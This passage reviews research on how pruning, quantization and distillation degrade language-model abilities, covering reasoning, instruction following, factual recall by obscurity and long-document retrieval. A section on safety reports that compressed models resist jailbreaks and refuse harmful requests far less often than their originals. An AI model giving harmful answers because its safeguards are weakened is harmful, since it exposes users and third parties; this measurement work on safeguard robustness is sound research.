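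Low-Rank Clone uses soft pruning, which compresses the teacher's weights into smaller matrices instead of cutting parts out. Its student is 43% smaller than its teacher, Qwen-2.5-7B, and kept 94% of the teacher's multilingual score and 91% of its instruction-following score. Minitron-Width kept about 65% and 45%, despite training on about ten times as much text. Von Rad and colleagues credit soft pruning for the difference. However, Minitron-Width started from a Llama teacher, and Qwen generally withstands compression better. After Wanda pruning, Qwen kept 93% of its multilingual score and Llama kept 68%. Low-Rank Clone's advantage in instruction following also shrinks at smaller sizes, where students of two 3-billion-parameter teachers kept only 60% and 41% of that score. All three Low-Rank Clone students lost much of their teachers' reasoning score, keeping 57%, 47% and 47%.

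### Model size, pruning location and calibration text

Smaller models degraded more under compression. On GSM8K, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 kept 12% of its original score after Wanda pruning, the 4-billion version kept 68% and the 14-billion version kept 88%. After GPTQ quantization, the same three models kept 83%, 96% and 97%. The results for the 32-billion version look like failed runs, because the original scored lower than the 4-billion model, the SparseGPT-pruned version scored 0.84%, and the Wanda-pruned version scored 72.55%, slightly above the original.

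Von Rad and colleagues also pruned one region of Llama at a time, either the attention weights, the feed-forward weights, the first half of the layers or the second half. In every case knowledge stayed above 92% and reasoning fell to between 10% and 21%. They read this as evidence that the bias does not depend on which region is pruned. The support is weak, because these copies had lost only about 10% of their weights but reasoned worse than the copy that had lost 50%, so something besides the amount of pruning must have differed between the two experiments.

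The calibration text matters more. Wanda and SparseGPT normally calibrate on passages from C4, a collection of web pages. Von Rad and colleagues replaced these with training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Llama pruned with SparseGPT then scored 55.0% on GSM8K instead of 36.9%, and its MMLU score rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. Part of the gain may come from matching the style of the test questions, since the calibration examples came from the same datasets. Even so, the default recipe causes a large part of the reasoning loss in pruned models. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which covered maths and code as well as simpler tasks, found that the quality of calibration text depends on how representative and diverse the activations it produces are.

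Quantized models did not benefit in the same way. With maths-heavy calibration, Llama quantized with AWQ gained about 5 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH-500, while Qwen lost 25 points on HellaSwag, a commonsense test on which its score had previously barely dropped. A developer can therefore change which ability looks fragile by replacing a few hundred passages of calibration text.

### Safety behaviour

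UniComp also covers safety, fairness, privacy and other reliability measures, taken from the existing TrustLLM collection. Across 17 model-method pairs, von Rad and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how well each compressed model kept its performance and how well it kept each kind of reliability. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Keeping performance correlated with keeping truthfulness (0.73), robustness (0.86) and ethics (0.90), but showed no significant relation to keeping safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) or privacy (0.33).

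The safety score averages three tests: resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers), refusing plainly harmful requests, and not refusing harmless ones. Llama kept its full knowledge score after GPTQ quantization, but its jailbreak resistance fell from 87% to 37%. Both Minitron students refused only about 36% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the original. A copy pruned by Wanda with the 2:4 pattern resisted 91% of jailbreaks but solved only 4.4% of GSM8K problems. A model that damaged may pass the jailbreak test because it can no longer write a useful harmful answer.

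The refusal results are more trustworthy than the jailbreak results. An automatic classifier graded both, and it agreed with human graders on all 13 refusal examples they checked but only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples. In one error, it marked a refusal written in altered spelling as harmful. The jailbreak scores also contain suspicious repeats. On a set of 1,300 prompts, three differently pruned Llama copies all scored exactly 90.97%, and three different compressed Qwen models all scored exactly 35.00%. The near-zero correlation for safety is therefore weak evidence of how independent safety and capability are. Still, a good capability score clearly does not guarantee intact refusals. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also reports that quantization significantly lowered scores on two tests of model safeguards, DeceptionBench and SORRYBench.

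### ACE-Compression: contrasts within each ability

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, tested more than 35 checkpoints made from six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of 4-bit quantization (BNB-nf4, AWQ and GPTQ) and SparseGPT pruning at 50%, with and without the 2:4 pattern. They left out distillation because a student differs from its parent in architecture, data and training objective, so the cause of a lost ability is hard to identify. Their ten benchmarks often score one task in two ways, which lets them compare a simple and a demanding version of the same ability.

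IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B followed 52.5% of individual instructions, down from 82.4%, and fully satisfied 39.4% of prompts, down from 74.7%. The pruned model thus kept 64% of its original score on individual instructions and 53% on whole prompts. Ning and colleagues conclude that compression breaks a model's ability to coordinate several requirements before it breaks its ability to recognize each one.

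The drop in accuracy on individual instructions is enough to explain the result, without a separate loss of coordination. If a model follows each instruction independently, its chance of following two falls from 0.824² = 68% to 0.525² = 28%, so it keeps 41% of its score on pairs, compared with 64% on single instructions. Many IFEval prompts contain only one instruction, so retention on whole prompts should fall between 41% and 64%, as it does. Whether or not coordination also suffers, requests with many conditions fail sooner.

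The comparison between broad and specialized knowledge uses two sets of multiple-choice questions, C-Eval for Chinese school and professional exams and RoleEval for facts about real and fictional people. When we subtract the 25% that guessing would give, Llama-3.1-8B follows the usual pattern under 2:4 pruning, keeping a larger share of its score on C-Eval than on RoleEval's Chinese questions. Without that subtraction the order is reversed, with 57% of the score kept on C-Eval and 68% on RoleEval, but both compressed scores are close to chance. The table shows how much of the score above chance each copy kept.

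| Llama-3.1-8B | C-Eval | RoleEval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 94% | 97% |
| BnB, 4-bit | 93% | 73% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 90% | 59% |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 47% | 38% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 18% | 13% |

With GPTQ, the model lost a tenth of its exam knowledge and two fifths of its knowledge about people, while with AWQ at the same number of bits it lost almost none of either. Specialized knowledge was more fragile under four of the five methods, and the size of the loss depended more on the method than on the bit count.

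A third contrast appears in coding, where the measured loss can depend on how many attempts are allowed. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and Ning and colleagues let each model try every problem up to 100 times. After unrestricted pruning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 70% of its original success rate on a single sampled attempt and 89% when any one of 100 attempts could count. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time and one that solves it 70% of the time will both almost certainly solve it within 100 attempts, so the second measure hides most of the lost reliability. Extra attempts made little difference for the badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B with 2:4 pruning, which kept 19% on one attempt and 21% on 100. The quantized copies mostly matched their originals, but some of these entries may be duplicates, because the 100-attempt results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and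 its BnB copy agree to four decimal places at every setting.

The remaining benchmarks cover social understanding and role-play, where pruning again lowered scores more than quantization did. On ToMBench, which tests reasoning about what other people think and feel, the quantized models kept 93% to 101% of their original score on every type of task. With 2:4 pruning, the models kept 57% on tasks that require understanding a hint and 84% on tasks about what words like "some" imply. In role-play, pruned models kept 88% of their score for accurate knowledge of a character and 75% for behaving like the character. Results on personality questionnaires were erratic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 2.0 for Machiavellianism originally, 7.4 after 4-bit BnB quantization and 2.8 after pruning removed half its weights. Since pruning is the harsher treatment but changed the score less, this looks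 more like instability than a trend towards a darker personality.

### How the protocol changes the ranking

A test shared by the two suites shows how much scoring rules can affect a result. Both tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K before and after removing half its weights with SparseGPT. In von Rad and colleagues' results, the pruned model's score was 86% of the original's. In Ning and colleagues' results, it was 93% if any correct final number counted, and 130% if the number had to follow a fixed answer marker. The original model usually omitted that marker, so the pruned model could score higher by using it. The studies also used different calibration text, with web pages in one and instructions in the other.

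Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, measured how answer format affects the loss of ability. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, and tested them on 16 tasks, each in four answer formats. They described the results with the formula c = e^(−n × h), where c is the share of the above-chance score that survives, h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. Under compression, n was 1.4 times as large for writing a bare answer as for choosing from a list, 2.1 times as large for writing it in JSON, a structured data format, and 6.5 times as large for writing it twice inside a template. If a compressed model keeps 80% of its above-chance score when choosing from a list, the formula predicts that it keeps 0.8^1.4 = 73% when writing a bare answer,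 63% when writing it in JSON and 23% when writing it twice inside a template.

Most of the extra loss in the template formats came from outputs that broke the template. At intermediate damage, these made up 83% of the errors on repeated answers, and most of them still contained the right answer. A test's format can also hide damage. *Jagged Robustness* found that a small, heavily quantized model could lose the ability to write coherent text and still produce valid scores on tests that only rank the supplied options. A suite that tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions and reasoning with written answers, as UniComp does, therefore mixes the fragility of each ability with that of its test format.

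With the format held fixed, short-answer tasks within a single model failed under the three compression methods in an order that closely matched the order under random damage such as added noise (median correlation 0.875). Tasks with small margins failed earlier. Across different models, the order was nearly the same under pruning but almost unrelated under GPTQ (median correlation 0.095). The order also held poorly for long outputs, where only 10 of 16 combinations of model and task kept their predicted position, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

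Other quantization results are similarly inconsistent across models. *Capability-Specific Degradation Patterns in Quantized Small Language Models* (Rahimov, 2026) compared seven models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in 16 bits and 4 bits. Scores on multilingual maths fell by 12% to 23% in the five models that could do it at all, and scores on commonsense questions fell by 2% to 5%. The order of the abilities between these two varied widely across models. Code generation fell by 23% in one model and rose by 6% in another. The average agreement between two models' rankings of which abilities degraded most was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the disagreement is noise.

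Zhou and colleagues give the best view of what is stable. They tested 76 quantized versions on 11 benchmarks and corrected for guessing. Across the 25 combinations of model and method at 3 bits in their main table, commonsense always held up best. Reasoning was weakest in 15 and knowledge in 10, often by only a point or two. The quantization method affected the size of the loss far more than the type of task did. Going from 4 bits to 3, retention fell by a median of 43.7 points with plain rounding and 5.9 points with SPQR, a more elaborate method.

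Most of these results come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, compressed with default settings. Larger models kept more of their scores in each suite that compared sizes. At 3 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 16% of its knowledge score and 21% of its reasoning score, while the 14-billion version kept 84% and 86%. At 2 bits, every size of Qwen3 kept less than 10% of its overall score. A ranking of which abilities degrade first in an 8-billion-parameter model therefore may not hold for a model ten times the size, or for the same model at a different precision.

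## Factual recall tests with common and rare facts

The knowledge tests in the broad suites were mostly multiple-choice. Researchers have used closed-book questions, which require recall, to test whether compressed models lose facts before other skills and rare facts before common ones. A further question is whether a fact that a compressed model fails to recall is gone from its weights or only harder to retrieve.

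### Facts compared with other skills

Early evidence that factual recall is the first ability to degrade came from pruning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which the models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

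The tasks differ in where the model can find the answer. In closed-book tasks, it has only the question. In open-book tasks, the prompt also contains a passage with the answer. In an overriding task, the passage gives a made-up answer, which the model has to repeat instead of the fact it learned in training. The remaining tasks need no facts. The prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label assigned by a hidden rule, and the model has to label a new set of numbers.

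| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Passage or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Passage or weights | 60% |
| DissentQA, overriding | Passage only | 70% |
| Labels from a linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Labels from a small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
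| Labels from a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

Some of these gaps overstate how well the tasks that rely on the prompt hold up. The 5% limit is looser where a model can guess. With two possible labels, a model that gets 80% right can fall to 76% and stay within the limit, despite losing 13% of its score above guessing. On the overriding task, forgetting can help, since a model that has lost the real answer has nothing to override. OPT-30B scored 9.7% better on that task after pruning. Neither problem affects the comparison between closed-book and open-book questions, which still differ by about 20 points of sparsity.

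Jin and colleagues found the same pattern without pruning, by comparing OPT models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. Moving from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one lowered accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, while on open-book questions even the 6.7-billion model stayed within that limit. Having fewer weights therefore seems to matter even without the damage that pruning does to the remaining ones. Jin and colleagues suggest, in line with the storage argument, that every independent fact needs its own share of the weights, while learning from examples may rely on a small set of weights that serves many tasks.

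They also pruned LLaMA-13B's attention and feed-forward layers separately. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights, while both reduced the model's ability to learn from examples by a similar amount. This fits other research that locates facts in the feed-forward layers, but those layers hold about two thirds of the weights, so pruning 60% of them removes about twice as many weights as pruning 60% of the attention layers.

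All this supports the claim that recall is more fragile than reading. It doesn't settle whether recall is more fragile than reasoning, and on that question one research group has reversed its own answer. In 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which memorization was more sensitive to precision than the use of knowledge. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, a revised version of that work, rank reasoning as the most sensitive. They quantized Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with GPTQ and fitted the results at 3, 4 and 8 bits with the formula

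−ln(a) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

where a is the accuracy above guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1. N is the number of parameters, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration passages and G the number of weights that share a step size. The left side is zero for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. A more negative β means that lowering the precision raises it faster. The fitted β was −0.96 for memorization, −0.98 for application (answering questions that need knowledge and common sense) and −1.36 for reasoning.

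The exponent for reasoning multiplies the value of −ln(a) that a model already has. Memorization starts with a higher value because small models recall few facts, so reasoning does not necessarily lose the largest share of its score. The next table shows the fitted formulas applied to Qwen3-8B with 128 calibration passages and groups of 128 weights. All scores are above guessing.

| Ability | Predicted score at 4 bits | Predicted score at 3 bits | Points lost | Share kept |
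|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 34% | 26% | 8 | 76% |
| Application | 62% | 55% | 7 | 89% |
| Reasoning | 48% | 37% | 11 | 76% |

Reasoning loses more points, but memorization and reasoning keep the same share of their original scores. The results are even closer for Llama-3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, where the exponent is −1.60 for memorization and −1.65 for reasoning, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

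This tie is more informative than it looks because the test formats here mostly favour reasoning, whereas UniComp's favoured knowledge. All five memorization tests require the model to produce the fact, while four of the five reasoning tests offer options, yet reasoning was still at least as fragile. However, two of the reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, are science questions that depend heavily on knowledge. The application tests are mostly easy ones such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which helps explain why application holds up best. The models are also small. When Zhou and colleagues tried the law on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which they had left out of the fit, its predictions were off by an average of 9.5 points for memorization and 2.9 for application.

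The order becomes clearer at 2 bits, where larger models keep factual recall better than reasoning. Models under 2 billion parameters collapsed on every task. Models of 4 billion or more could still recall and apply knowledge if the groups of weights were small and the calibration set was large enough, but no setting restored their reasoning. Small groups reduce the memory saving, because storing a 16-bit step size for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 2.5 bits. *Optimizing Memory vs. Accuracy in Reasoning Models Cannot Be Scale-Agnostic* similarly reports that higher precision is critical for logical reasoning, while 4 bits remain effective for tasks that depend on knowledge.

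The best evidence that quantization harms factual recall more than other abilities is at 4 bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, gave Llama-3.1-8B short statements to complete, such as "The capital of [X] is", covering 39 kinds of fact. The original model completed 7,777 of them correctly. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, it got 2,116 of those (27%) wrong. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters lost about 12%. The quantized Llama kept 95% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 90% of its score on GSM8K, a school maths test.

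Those percentages are not quite comparable, because the 27% counts every right answer that became wrong but leaves out wrong answers that became right, while the MMLU and GSM8K figures are net changes. Even so, a 4-bit model that looks almost intact on benchmarks may fail to state many facts that it stated before. At 3 bits, maths became the bigger problem, with Llama keeping only 18% of its GSM8K score compared with 63% of its above-chance MMLU score. The evidence is therefore consistent with recall starting to decline at milder quantization and long written reasoning declining more sharply below 4 bits, though no study here measures both with the same format at every step.

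### Sorting facts by obscurity

Testing whether models lose rare facts before common ones requires questions ranked by how rare the facts are. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes contains 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li generated 401 of the questions with GPT-5, mostly for the easier tiers, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't learned. Questions for the harder tiers came from Wikidata, a public fact database (557 questions), and the publication records of computer scientists (345), along with 97 supplementary questions. Another model grades the answers.

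Li assigns each question to a tier by testing six marker models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest marker that answers it correctly. If a larger marker fails a question that a smaller one answered, Li discards the question as ambiguous, which removed about 15% of the candidates. The table shows an example question from each tier and the score of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, from Migdał's test in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*. The last column shows how many points a model gains on each tier, on average, with ten times as many parameters.

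| Tier | Smallest marker that answers | Example question | Qwen3.6 27B, 16 bits | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy? | 99.5% | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | What is Saturn's second-largest moon? | 97.5% | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Who composed the opera *Prince Igor*? | 78.5% | 28 |
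| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | What is the highest mountain in Oceania? | 38% | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When did the Norwegian Olympic Museum open? | 10% | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | What is a certain computer scientist's research field? | 3% | 8 |
| 7 | None of the six | When did a certain bridge in El Brull, Spain, open? | 4% | 2 |

The overall score is the average of the scores on the seven tiers. Across 93 open-weight models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, it rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by about 16 points for every tenfold increase. Model size explains 91% of the variation. The score gives only a rough estimate of a single model's size, with a 90% prediction interval from about a third of the estimate to three times it. For large models that use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicts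 the score better than the number in use, so their facts seem to be spread across all their weights.

Li used the same data to test whether newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size. The "Densing Law", which other researchers described in 2025, holds that the number of parameters needed to reach a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points on this benchmark, so if the law applied to facts, a model of fixed size should gain 15.4 points a year. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 1.6 points a year, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

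Reasoning scores did improve at fixed size. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models of the same size gained about 2 points a month, according to scores that their developers published. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they gained 0.03 points a month, though only 10 models had published scores. The contrast supports Li's claim that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. Newer models that reason better than older ones of the same size have no extra room for facts, so shrinking them should remove as much factual knowledge as shrinking the older models would.

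Li revised the benchmark after two outside reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, checked an early version. They found that the scoring did not match its description and that the size estimates for proprietary models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty. Every model had scored near zero in tier 7 of the early version, but without the penalty the median model scores about 8%, partly by lucky guesses. Li also excluded 89 questions with problems such as researchers who share a name, which slightly improved the fit and barely changed the other results.

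The remaining weakness is that a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. The UniComp safety results showed that compression can change how often a model refuses, so a compressed model's score could change even if it had kept all its facts.

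The tiers rank facts by which models know them, which is related to how often the facts appear in training text but isn't the same. For 78 questions about places and institutions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between an English Wikipedia page's views and the share of models that answered correctly. Facts about well-known subjects can still be rare. For the most prominent subjects, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. Texts about a famous bridge name it, but only a few give its opening year.

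### Fifty-five versions of one model

Migdał ran Li's questions on 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B. Some came from Unsloth and Bartowski, who publish quantized models, and Migdał made others with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Versions with 5 bits or more, which take up at least 20 GB, scored the same as the 16-bit original. Scores fell among the 3-bit versions and more steeply among the 2-bit ones. Migdał thinks a good 4-bit version is probably fine and an 8-bit one is a safe choice.

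These files hold more facts per gigabyte than smaller models do. A 16-bit model that takes up 20 GB has about 10 billion parameters, and on Li's line it would score about 7 points lower than a model with 27 billion. The 5-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B is the same size and loses no points. Migdał's explanation is that mild rounding removes only noise. Below some level of precision, however, the score falls faster than it would with a smaller trained model, because training fits the smaller model's weights to the text, while rounding doesn't use the text and is designed at most to keep the model close to the original.

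The trivia score was more closely related to how far each version had drifted from the original than to file size. Migdał measured this drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. Its correlation with the trivia score was −0.98. This agrees with Felicio's finding that methods that change the probabilities by the same amount also change about the same number of tokens. KL divergence is also an easy check for anyone choosing among files, since it can be measured on any text without an answer key.

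The chart supports the description that the most obscure facts disappeared first, but tiers 5 to 7 can explain little of the fall in the overall score because the original model already did badly on them. It scored 10%, 3% and 4% on 200 questions each, or about 34 right answers out of 600. If quantization erased all of them, the overall score would fall by only 2.4 points. Any larger fall must include facts from tiers 1 to 4. Tiers 3 and 4 are the most likely source, because the model knew many of those facts and size matters most there.

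The ranking is also partly built into the test, because tier 3 consists of facts that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled and a 7-billion-parameter one did not. If quantization makes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen behave more like a smaller Qwen, it will lose tier 3 before tier 2 almost by definition. The result is still informative, because quantization could have damaged facts at random and evidently does not. But it shows that quantized models lose the facts that smaller models lack, which are not necessarily the rarest facts in the training text.

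The results in ACE-Compression fit this pattern, since four of five methods damaged knowledge about individual people more than knowledge from school and professional exams. However, a model may lose more on common facts because it knew more of them to begin with. In one test with biographies, accuracy fell most for the most frequently mentioned people because the original model already scored poorly on the rare ones. The largest losses in accuracy points should therefore be on moderately obscure facts that the original model knew fairly well, while the largest losses as a share of what it knew should be on the rarest facts. Migdał's findings come from one model and one set of 1,400 questions, so the bit count at which losses begin may differ for other models or questions.

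This model's factual recall and its other skills did not decline together. Migdał had earlier asked versions of it to draw pelicans riding bicycles as vector graphics. Quantization to 4 bits or more made no difference to the drawings, and at 3 bits the decline was visible only in averages over many samples. Knowledge that looks like trivia can still matter for practical work. Migdał gives the example of programming, where a model needs to know the quirks of thousands of software packages and can't work out most of them by reasoning. A compressed model can make up for missing knowledge if it can search the documentation and has time to do so.

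### Erased or only harder to produce

When a compressed model gets a fact wrong, the right answer may still rank near the top of its possible next tokens, as the margin argument predicts for mild compression. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Benchmark Illusion* by pruning half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda. They asked the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, using two main methods. In one, the model wrote its own answer, always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding). In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four supplied answers.

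Among questions that the original model had answered correctly both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list, the pruned model failed to write about 28% of the answers but still chose them from the list. The rate was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427", while the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The first token of the correct answer had dropped to third place among the pruned model's predictions, but the model still chose the right answer from four options.

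Across all the answers that the model could choose but no longer write, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For questions that the original model had also failed, the median rank was 17. Pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% with greedy decoding. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and counted a success if any was right, the rate fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This second measure is lenient, like the 100 attempts in the coding test, and better indicates whether the model can produce an answer than whether a user would see it.

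A better control is to retest only the questions that a model got wrong when answering greedily. Ten random attempts produced the right answer for 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the original model's, averaged over five runs, so the pruned model's mistakes are easier to undo. Adding one worked example to the prompt also shrank the gap between the original and pruned models from 12.5 points to 1.0 in Arabic and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili, although part of that gain may come from showing the model the expected answer format.

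In Bengali and Telugu, ten attempts recovered only 12% of the failures, so more of the loss there may be real. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, pruning hurt the ability to choose an answer as much as the ability to write one, which looks more like erasure. The size threshold is less clear across model families, since Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B but showed a strong gap between the two abilities. Calibrating the pruning on text in all nine languages improved both abilities but left the gap unchanged.

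Wen and colleagues' experiment also doesn't quite test memory, because the prompts contained the passage each question came from and the model could have read the answer there. The failures show that pruning can weaken a model's ability to put an available answer into words, but not that a fact stored only in the weights survives in the same way. The passage may also make the multiple-choice version too easy, because the wrong options were answers to other questions and in many cases only the right one would have matched the passage. Accuracy barely changed when Wen and colleagues tried wrong options spelled more like the right one, but those options also came from other questions.

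Zhou and colleagues had models complete statements without giving them any passages, which tests stored facts directly. They tracked the rank of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B as precision fell. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually slipped in rank but stayed among the top five. At 2 bits, its rank fell to the thousands, close to random, and accuracy dropped to zero as the model filled the blank with common words and punctuation such as "the" or a full stop.

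Zhou and colleagues examined the network's state after each layer to find where it lost the answer. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into next-token probabilities as though that layer were the last one. In the original model, the right answer's probability rose in the middle and later layers. In the 4-bit model, it rose even for facts that the model ended up getting wrong, but the rise was weaker, and a competing word overtook the answer before the end. In the 2-bit model, it never rose. They call the 4-bit pattern signal degradation and the 2-bit pattern computation collapse.

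To check these readings, they ran the original and quantized models on the same statement, then copied the original's state at one layer and one word into the quantized model. In the 4-bit model, copying the state at the last token of the subject's name in an early layer raised the probability of the right answer, so its later layers could still use good information. The same change had no effect in the 2-bit model, because its later layers no longer worked well enough to pass the information on.

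Changes in the feed-forward layers explain the 2-bit failure. These layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which an input activates a few neurons that add information to the model's state. Each neuron has a gate value whose sign largely determines whether the neuron is active. At 2 bits, rounding reversed the sign of more than 30% of the gates, and the most active 1% of neurons had little overlap with the original model's, so the model looked up the wrong entries. At 4 bits, most of the same neurons were still active.

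The damage at 2 bits also began in the first layers. Zhou and colleagues took statements that both the original and the 4-bit model completed correctly, then quantized only the first layers to 2 bits and left the rest in 16 bits.

| Layers in 2 bits | Statements still completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First layer | 65% |
| First two | 42% |
| First three | 25% |
| First four | 11% |
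| First six | 3% |

The 4-bit losses were easier to repair. For Llama and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight and recovered 68% and 67% of the lost facts. In Qwen and Gemma, the damage was spread over all the layers, so Zhou and colleagues instead protected the individual weights most sensitive to rounding, which recovered 40% and 34%. They then found the layer at which the model was most confident and multiplied the scores it gave to possible answers. Together, the two steps recovered 64% to 81% of the lost facts in the four models.

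These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that the 4-bit weights still held the facts. The first step puts back information from the original weights, so it shows which part of the rounding did the damage, but it cannot show that the rounded weights still held the fact. The second step comes closer to showing this because it strengthens a signal already present in the network, and it added 7 to 40 points. However, Zhou and colleagues chose a different multiplier for each model, and they report results only for the facts that quantization had broken, although strengthening one layer's answers might have broken others.

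Which facts a model loses seems to depend partly on the model and not only on the quantization method. Of the facts that Llama lost under GPTQ, it recalled 28% under AWQ at 4 bits, 18% at 3 bits and none at 2 bits. If the two methods damaged facts independently, Llama should have kept most of these facts under AWQ. Some facts are apparently fragile under any rounding, which fits the finding that quantized models tend to lose facts that few other models know.

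None of the repairs worked at 2 bits, including EoRA, a method that adds a small correction to the compressed weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a 2-bit model needs further training. But their 2-bit test used groups of 128 weights, and the same team's scaling-law paper found that smaller groups let larger models keep some factual recall at 2 bits. The bit count alone therefore does not determine which kind of failure occurs.

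## Tests with long documents and with languages other than English

A user can supply facts that a model has lost by putting a document in the prompt, as long as the model can still find what it needs there. Jin and colleagues' pruned models kept this ability longer than closed-book recall, but those tests supplied a passage rather than a whole book. On documents of 64,000 tokens or more, 4-bit quantization can do damage that doesn't show up on short benchmarks. Compression also often reduces performance more in other languages than in English, though this pattern is much less regular.

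### Retrieval from long documents

The usual test for long documents, called a needle in a haystack, hides a short statement, such as a key and its value, in long filler text and asks the model for the value. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, ran two such tests and three others, with about 9,700 examples in all. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion, each in BF16 and in five quantized versions: FP8, 8-bit GPTQ, and 4-bit AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4.

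The first retrieval test, RULER, has 900 English examples at lengths of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, in which the model must tell several keys or several values apart. The second, ONERULER, has 7,800 examples in 26 languages. Half of them contain one needle, and the other half contain four decoys and no needle, so the correct answer is that the needle is missing.

Across all five tests, the two 8-bit methods lost an average of 0.2 and 0.8 points, though the paper is inconsistent about which method lost which amount. AWQ lost 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and BNB-nf4 6.9. Losses were larger on long retrieval. Mekala and colleagues fitted a regression to all 27,000 RULER answers, which gives the following estimated accuracy for a typical model on a typical task.

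| Format | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 78% | 60% |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2% | 78% | 59% |
| FP8 | 98.4% | 77% | 55% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2% | 77% | 52% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3% | 72% | 46% |
| BNB-nf4, 4-bit | 99.2% | 64% | 32% |

The 28-point gap for BNB-nf4 at 128,000 tokens is in line with the paper's headline figure, an average loss of up to 23 points at that length. The two figures need not match exactly, because the first describes a typical model and the second averages five very different models. The 5-point loss for FP8 was not statistically significant.

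The column for 8,000 tokens shows little damage mostly because the test is so easy at that length. With 4-bit GPTQ, the error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.4% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. This is a ceiling effect, and a harder test might have shown damage in short documents too. Accuracy did not always fall more on the harder RULER tasks. BNB-nf4 did the most harm on the simplest one, which has a single needle.

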